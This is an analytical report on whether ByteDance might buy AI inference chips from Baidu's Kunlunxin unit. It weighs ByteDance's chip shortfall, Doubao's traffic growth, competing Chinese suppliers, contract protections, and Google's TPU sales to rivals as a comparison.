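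Baidu's own need for chips is growing too. The number of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) used daily inside the company rose from 5,000 to 37,000 in a year, according to the Caixin feature. Better software can meet some of this demand, which could free some chips for sale. Baidu reports that it made Ernie 5.5 Flash generate text 6.2 times as fast on the P800 in a test of response speed, though the gain in total output may be smaller.

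Outside sales spread the cost of designing a chip over more cards. Suppose a new generation costs 1 billion yuan to develop. That is about 4,550 yuan per card if Baidu makes 220,000 cards, and about 3,700 if it makes 50,000 more. The saving of about 850 yuan is less than 3 percent of a card's price, so a single order from ByteDance would help only a little, though repeated orders over several generations would help more.

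A large customer could also help Kunlunxin get more chips made. SMIC gives priority to long-standing commitments, and Kunlunxin could commit to more wafers if ByteDance promised to buy for several years or paid in advance. The extra chips would probably take a year or more to arrive. Having ByteDance as a customer would also strengthen Kunlunxin's planned listing.

Selling to ByteDance would help a company that competes with Baidu in chatbots and cloud computing. But refusing to sell would protect Baidu only if ByteDance couldn't get equivalent chips elsewhere. ByteDance already has other Chinese suppliers, so a refusal would probably slow Doubao's growth only slightly, and Kunlunxin would lose the revenue. Baidu gives up more by selling when the chips would otherwise go to its own cloud customers, and as of November 2026 those customers were signing up for years ahead.

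## Why would ByteDance buy from a rival?

ByteDance would buy from Baidu mainly because it can't get enough AI chips elsewhere. In 2026 it had the money for far more than its suppliers could deliver, and Kunlunxin's chips already ran a large chatbot and search service. A contract could reduce most of the risks of buying from a competitor, but it could not guarantee delivery during a shortage. ByteDance therefore has a fairly good case for placing a limited order but a weak one for making Kunlunxin a main supplier.

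### Doubao's traffic and ByteDance's budget

Doubao had 345 million monthly users in the first quarter of 2026, according to QuestMobile figures cited in 钛媒体's *字节跳动再出手！国产GPU的好日子，还在后头？*, a column about ByteDance's chip purchases. By May it had 368 million, 182 percent more than a year earlier, 巨潮WAVE wrote. Traffic grew much faster, with the Doubao models processing 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024 and 180 trillion in June 2026, according to 李 (2026), in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*. Between March and June 2026, daily traffic rose by half. Most of that increase must have come from heavier use, since user numbers rose only slightly. 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) attributes it to coding, AI agents and video generation.

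ByteDance probably couldn't free many chips by turning away cloud customers. 证券时报 reports that Volcano Engine handled 49.5 percent of the 1,944 trillion tokens that customers of Chinese public clouds used in 2025. Volcano Engine's share comes to about 2.6 trillion tokens a day. The Doubao models' total traffic in mid-2025 was a little under 18 trillion a day, so outside customers accounted for very roughly a seventh of it and ByteDance's own products for most of the rest. Outside customers' share may have grown since, because the number of companies using more than a trillion tokens a year doubled to over 200 in the first half of 2026.

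ByteDance has a strong reason to look for cheap inference because most people use Doubao for free. More than 200 million people used the app each day in the first half of 2026, but it earned less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from e-commerce commissions, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). At less than 0.005 yuan per user a day, a year of this income would not pay for the 50,000 Iluvatar chips in the reported order. ByteDance launched a paid version in late June, which may have increased revenue.

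ByteDance can afford the chips. In May, it raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion (about $30 billion), according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). Feng's sources attributed the increase to the company's growing commitment to AI and the rising price of memory chips. They also said a larger share of the budget would go to Chinese chips, but did not give a figure.

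By September, ByteDance was discussing spending up to $70 billion in 2026, more than twice its 2025 spending, and perhaps $100 billion in 2027, according to 丁 (2026), *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. The May and September figures may not be comparable, since Feng describes the original 160 billion yuan as spending on AI, while the later figure seems to cover the whole company. ByteDance asked banks for $20 billion and arranged $29.6 billion, at one of the lowest interest rates for a Chinese technology company. Its net profit was $20 billion in the first half of the year, slightly less than a year earlier because of its AI spending, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

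ByteDance wanted about a million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 cards because demand exceeded what Huawei and other Chinese makers could supply, according to *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). That figure gives some idea of how many chips ByteDance lacked. China's industry ministry had asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others in September how many of the cards they planned to buy. The card is for high-end professional computers, and some executives expected it to fall outside the US export limits.

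By 20 October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards, and Nvidia was likely to fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders, according to Reuters figures in Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026). In November, Radar Digital's *Nvidia* put Chinese orders at 6 million cards and projected deliveries of about 1 percent of that, or 60,000, by early 2027. If Nvidia divided those cards in proportion to the orders, ByteDance would get about 10,000 of the million it ordered. Buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need, so the true shortfall was probably smaller than the orders suggest, but it was still much larger than Kunlunxin could fill on its own.

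### Which chips does ByteDance use for what?

ByteDance has separate supply chains for training and inference chips. According to Lv and Chen, Huawei's Ascend chips do pre-training, Cambricon's handle some mid-range and high-end inference, and Iluvatar's Zhikai chips would serve heavy online traffic. 钛媒体 instead describes both Huawei and Cambricon as suppliers of training chips. Cambricon sells chips that can do both training and inference, so both accounts may be partly right.

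Kunlunxin would compete mostly with Cambricon and Iluvatar for the inference work. Li Yuxuan, who heads AI infrastructure technology at the Chinese model developer ModelBest, told Lv and Chen that inference needs far more computing in total than training but demands less of connections between chips, memory bandwidth and software. This is reasonable for connections and software but less convincing for memory bandwidth, which largely determines how fast a chatbot writes its answers.

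The table compares the three Chinese suppliers with Kunlunxin. The Huawei figures come from a March 2026 Reuters report, the Cambricon figures from a December 2025 Bloomberg report, and the Iluvatar figures from the June reports and Huatai's forecast.

| Supplier | Work at ByteDance | Reported orders from ByteDance | Output planned or forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Mainly training | Planned to order the Ascend 950PR; number not given | About 750,000 of the 950PR |
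| Cambricon | Inference, possibly also training | More than half of Cambricon's orders | 500,000 |
| Iluvatar | Inference | 50,000 under discussion, some possibly delivered | A little over 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin | None known | None known | 220,000 to 250,000, estimated from revenue forecasts |

**Huawei** makes the most chips, but also has the most customers waiting. DeepSeek was reportedly ordering 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, despite concerns about their performance and delivery times, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026). That order would equal a fifth of the cards Huawei shipped in 2025. At an estimated $16,000 each, the chips would cost more than three times as much as the average Kunlunxin card in 2025. But they are newer and should be much faster than a P800, so the price per token might not differ as much.

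Cambricon already depends heavily on ByteDance, and ByteDance may depend quite heavily on Cambricon. Bloomberg reported that only about a fifth of the dies for Cambricon's most advanced chips worked, which makes 500,000 chips look ambitious. Cambricon reportedly has 9 to 11 percent of SMIC's advanced production line, which would give it fewer than 300,000 chips if it got as many from each wafer as other customers. ByteDance would have good reason to line up another inference supplier in case Cambricon fell short.

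**Iluvatar** may be the easiest to switch to. People in the industry told 巨潮WAVE that over 80 percent of code written for Nvidia's chips should in theory move to Iluvatar's without trouble, though the rest could include the most performance-critical parts. Iluvatar is also small. Its inference chips brought in 339 million yuan in 2025, and a ByteDance order of 50,000 chips would take about half of the company's expected output for 2026.

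ByteDance could also buy from other Chinese makers. Alibaba's T-Head shipped more than twice as many cards as Kunlunxin in 2025, but buying from it would help a stronger chatbot competitor than Baidu. There appears to be no report of ByteDance considering T-Head's chips.

### ByteDance's own chips

ByteDance has been working on its own AI chips for years. In June 2024, the US chip designer Broadcom was already supplying it with a 7-nanometre AI processor, and the two companies were discussing a 5-nanometre one, according to Fortune (2024). In February 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance was talking to Samsung about making an inference chip of ByteDance's own design, and that it wanted at least 100,000 that year and eventually up to 350,000. A ByteDance spokesperson called the information about the project inaccurate but did not say how.

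The processor ByteDance plans for early 2027 would not replace Kunlunxin's chips. *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026), a South China Morning Post article, describes it as a central processor, and central processors are far too slow to run a large model for millions of users. ByteDance is working with the US company Qualcomm to speed up development and secure foundry capacity. *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026) seems to be about the same project, but its title overstates what the chip could do.

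The custom chips ByteDance was discussing with MediaTek in October could be a closer substitute. *TikTok owner ByteDance in advanced talks to buy custom AI chips* (Sunil, 2026) links the talks to growing demand and US export restrictions. But the US licence rules for foreign foundries also apply to chips ByteDance designs. ByteDance could keep the chip weak enough to avoid needing a licence, or have SMIC make it and join the same queue as Kunlunxin.

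ByteDance may also have trouble getting parts. *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports that ByteDance is competing with Huawei and the chipmaker Hygon for substrates, the small layered boards that connect a packaged chip to the card beneath it. ByteDance was reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on them by 2030. This would be half of its entire 2026 budget as of May, which seems too much for one component, so the figure may include other things. Still, a company that only bought finished cards would not need substrates, so the report suggests that ByteDance plans to make its own chips in large numbers.

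These projects make a long contract with Baidu less valuable to ByteDance. If ByteDance expects its own inference chip to be ready in 2028, it would want Kunlunxin's chips in 2026 and 2027 and few after that. But a commitment for several years would make it easier for Kunlunxin to reserve foundry capacity.

### Which chipmakers did analysts expect to gain?

In June 2026, analysts expected ByteDance's spending to help smaller Chinese chipmakers, though these companies would have to show that they could deliver in large numbers. Liu lists Biren, MetaX, Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame, and reports that analysts thought Iluvatar had the best chance. *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (Chen, 2026), in the Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes, described the Iluvatar order as potentially one of the most important commercial wins so far for China's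 AI chip industry.

钛媒体 wrote that shares in Cambricon, a larger supplier, rose more than 16 percent to a record high on 18 June, about as much as Iluvatar's, though the news was about an order for Iluvatar. Investors may have concluded that ByteDance would buy more from all its Chinese suppliers.

No analyst seems to have publicly doubted a deal with Baidu in June. Liu's analysts left Kunlunxin off their list, but the list was of smaller rivals to Huawei and Cambricon, and Kunlunxin shipped about as many cards as Cambricon in 2025. They may also have seen it as Baidu's internal supplier. The Next Web counted Kunlunxin as a possible fourth Chinese supplier and did not mention ByteDance's rivalry with Baidu as an obstacle.

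### What would Baidu's chips add?

The extra volume would be useful but small. The earlier estimate that 50,000 P800s could process 15 trillion tokens a day assumed a small model. Even at that rate, the chips would cover only about three weeks of growth in Doubao's traffic at its March-to-June pace. ByteDance would need many orders of this size from several suppliers, which is a reason to include Kunlunxin.

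Kunlunxin's chips also have a better record in this kind of work than Iluvatar's, because they already run Baidu's chatbot. That experience should help with running Doubao, though Doubao gets much more traffic.

A fourth supplier would make ByteDance less vulnerable to problems at any one chip designer. Suppose Cambricon provides half of ByteDance's new inference chips and delivers only two thirds of them on time, leaving ByteDance short by 17 percent. If purchases from Kunlunxin reduce Cambricon's share to a third, the same delay leaves ByteDance short by 11 percent. But this protects ByteDance only if the suppliers run into trouble separately. Huawei and Cambricon both depend on SMIC, and Kunlunxin's M100 probably does too. A fault at SMIC or a new US restriction on its chipmaking equipment would affect all three. The P800 would spread the risk better because Samsung probably made it, but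 Kunlunxin can't easily get more of them.

Li also mentioned bargaining power as a reason to have several suppliers. Bargaining probably works best with small companies, and Liu's sources said ByteDance got its Iluvatar chips at a favourable price. Huawei has less reason to offer a discount when other customers will take everything it makes. Kunlunxin was in between, because it had more orders than it could easily fill but was about to sell shares and would have valued a famous customer.

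ByteDance could start by using the chips to generate synthetic training data, since no user is waiting for the output and a server that fails can repeat its work. Its AI research team, Seed, estimates that producing 100 trillion usable tokens of this data may require generating about 1,000 trillion, Yicai reported. At the speed Baidu measured with Qwen3-8B, 50,000 P800s would need more than four months to generate that many tokens, and a larger model would take much longer. This would test the chips under a heavy load without putting Doubao at risk, and would free Nvidia or Huawei chips for other jobs.

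### Could a contract make a rival safe to buy from?

ByteDance would be paying a competitor, which is the most obvious objection to buying the chips. At the average 2025 price, 50,000 Kunlunxin cards would cost 1.5 billion yuan. That is less than 1 percent of ByteDance's May budget, but almost a quarter of Nomura's estimate of Kunlunxin's 2026 revenue. Little of the money would directly fund Baidu's chatbot, because it would stay in Kunlunxin unless Kunlunxin paid a dividend, and Baidu owns only about 58 percent of the company.

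Having ByteDance as a customer could be worth more to Baidu than the revenue from the order. If the order raised Kunlunxin's value by just 1 percent at the $50 billion it was seeking, Baidu's stake would gain about $290 million, more than the roughly $220 million ByteDance would pay for the whole order. A confidentiality clause could keep Kunlunxin from advertising the deal, but a prospectus would have to disclose that one customer provided so much revenue, and readers could probably guess which. ByteDance could ask for a share of the gain. In October 2025, for example, the US chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares at almost no cost as OpenAI deployed AMD's chips. A similar arrangement with Kunlunxin would compensate ByteDance, but would also make it a part-owner of a company that Baidu controls.

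ByteDance would also risk **revealing its plans**. A large order would show Kunlunxin how quickly ByteDance expects its traffic to grow, and requests for new software could reveal how ByteDance's unpublished models work. Kunlunxin could promise to keep this information from Baidu and assign separate engineers to ByteDance. ByteDance could also order through a server maker and write the sensitive software itself.

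Those measures would work better if Kunlunxin were more separate from Baidu. Baidu hosts the open-source software for running models on the P800, and engineers from its cloud business help improve it, so ByteDance's questions could easily reach Baidu employees. As the controlling shareholder, Baidu would also normally see Kunlunxin's sales forecasts. The damage would probably be limited, though, because ByteDance already publishes its token traffic, and an order for one part of its inference work wouldn't show Baidu how many chips ByteDance was buying from other suppliers.

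**Losing priority in a shortage** is harder to solve. A contract could set delivery dates and make Kunlunxin pay for delays, but these payments are usually capped, and Baidu might find it worthwhile to pay. If the cap were 10 percent of the price, or 3,000 yuan per card, Baidu's cloud could earn that back in three months by renting out the card at the 1,000 yuan a month assumed earlier. Baidu would bear only 58 percent of Kunlunxin's loss and keep all the rent, so it would come out ahead in less than two months, before electricity costs.

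ByteDance could ask for much higher penalties for missed deliveries, or pay in advance for particular batches of wafers so that Kunlunxin couldn't legally send those chips elsewhere. Kunlunxin's independent directors might also object if Baidu took chips that the company had promised to someone else. These protections wouldn't help if the foundry delivered too few wafers or a new US rule stopped production, since contracts often excuse a supplier in such cases. Compensation also wouldn't replace the computing capacity Doubao needs to answer users' questions. ByteDance's best protection would be to keep the order small enough that it could manage without the chips.

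ByteDance would also have another software platform to maintain. It already has to support software from Nvidia, Huawei and Cambricon, and from Iluvatar if that deal went through. To reduce this work, Kunlunxin could lend engineers and guarantee how quickly they would fix faults, and ByteDance could use the chips for only a few models that change slowly. But Kunlunxin's engineers would need to see ByteDance's models, which would make the secrecy problem worse.

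Because Baidu owns Kunlunxin, ByteDance would be paying a competitor and could reveal its plans to it. Any new supplier, whoever owned it, would add software work and might deliver late. Tencent has reportedly bought Kunlunxin chips, which suggests that Baidu's ownership doesn't rule out a sale to a competitor, though the size of those purchases is unknown.

### Does Google's sale of chips to competitors support the case?

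Google designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) for its own services and began renting them to cloud customers in 2018. Its best-known outside customer is Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, and in April 2026 it agreed to take several gigawatts of additional capacity, starting in 2027. Meta, which competes with Google in advertising as well as AI, reportedly signed a deal in February 2026 to rent TPUs for billions of dollars.

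Some of these chips are sold rather than rented. Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, disclosed in December 2025 that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of complete TPU systems from it. A ByteDance purchase from Kunlunxin would be closer to this than to a rental. A buyer depends less on its competitor than a renter does, because it keeps the chips even if relations break down, though it may still need software updates and spare parts.

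Anthropic's purchases from Google show that an AI company can rely on a direct competitor's chips at very large scale. Anthropic also has some protections that ByteDance would want. It uses Amazon's and Nvidia's chips as well as Google's. Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, so it gains when Anthropic does well. Baidu is not known to own any part of ByteDance, so it would have less reason to treat ByteDance generously in a shortage.

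OpenAI's experience with Google was less encouraging. In June 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had begun renting TPUs, but that Google was not offering it the most powerful ones. OpenAI then said it was testing some TPUs and had no plans to use them on a large scale. ByteDance could end up in the same position with Baidu, getting P800s while Baidu keeps most of the first M100s. A company can also test a competitor's chips without becoming a major customer, as OpenAI said it was doing, and this may be what the sources meant when they said ByteDance was considering Kunlunxin.

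Google can also supply far more chips than Baidu. A million TPUs is more than eight times the number of cards Kunlunxin shipped in 2025, and Google can use TSMC's most advanced processes, which US rules bar Kunlunxin from using. TPUs are among the best chips available for AI, so Anthropic had good technical reasons to choose them, but Kunlunxin's P800 did worse than Nvidia's H20 in Baidu's own comparison.

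Anthropic can also buy as many of Nvidia's best chips as it can afford and Nvidia can deliver, but ByteDance can't do that in China. This restriction makes ByteDance more likely to accept a weaker chip from a competitor, because Kunlunxin has to compare well only with Huawei, Cambricon and the smaller Chinese makers. It also weakens ByteDance's negotiating position. Anthropic can move more of its work to Nvidia's or Amazon's chips if Google treats it badly, whereas ByteDance would probably face waiting lists at other Chinese suppliers if Baidu delayed its order.

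A change in policy could quickly reduce ByteDance's need for Kunlunxin's chips. If Nvidia were allowed to fill ByteDance's order for a million RTX PRO 5500s, most of the money ByteDance had spent adapting its software to Kunlunxin's chips would be wasted. ByteDance would therefore probably prefer a small first order with an option to buy more, even though a larger commitment would give it a better claim to scarce chips.
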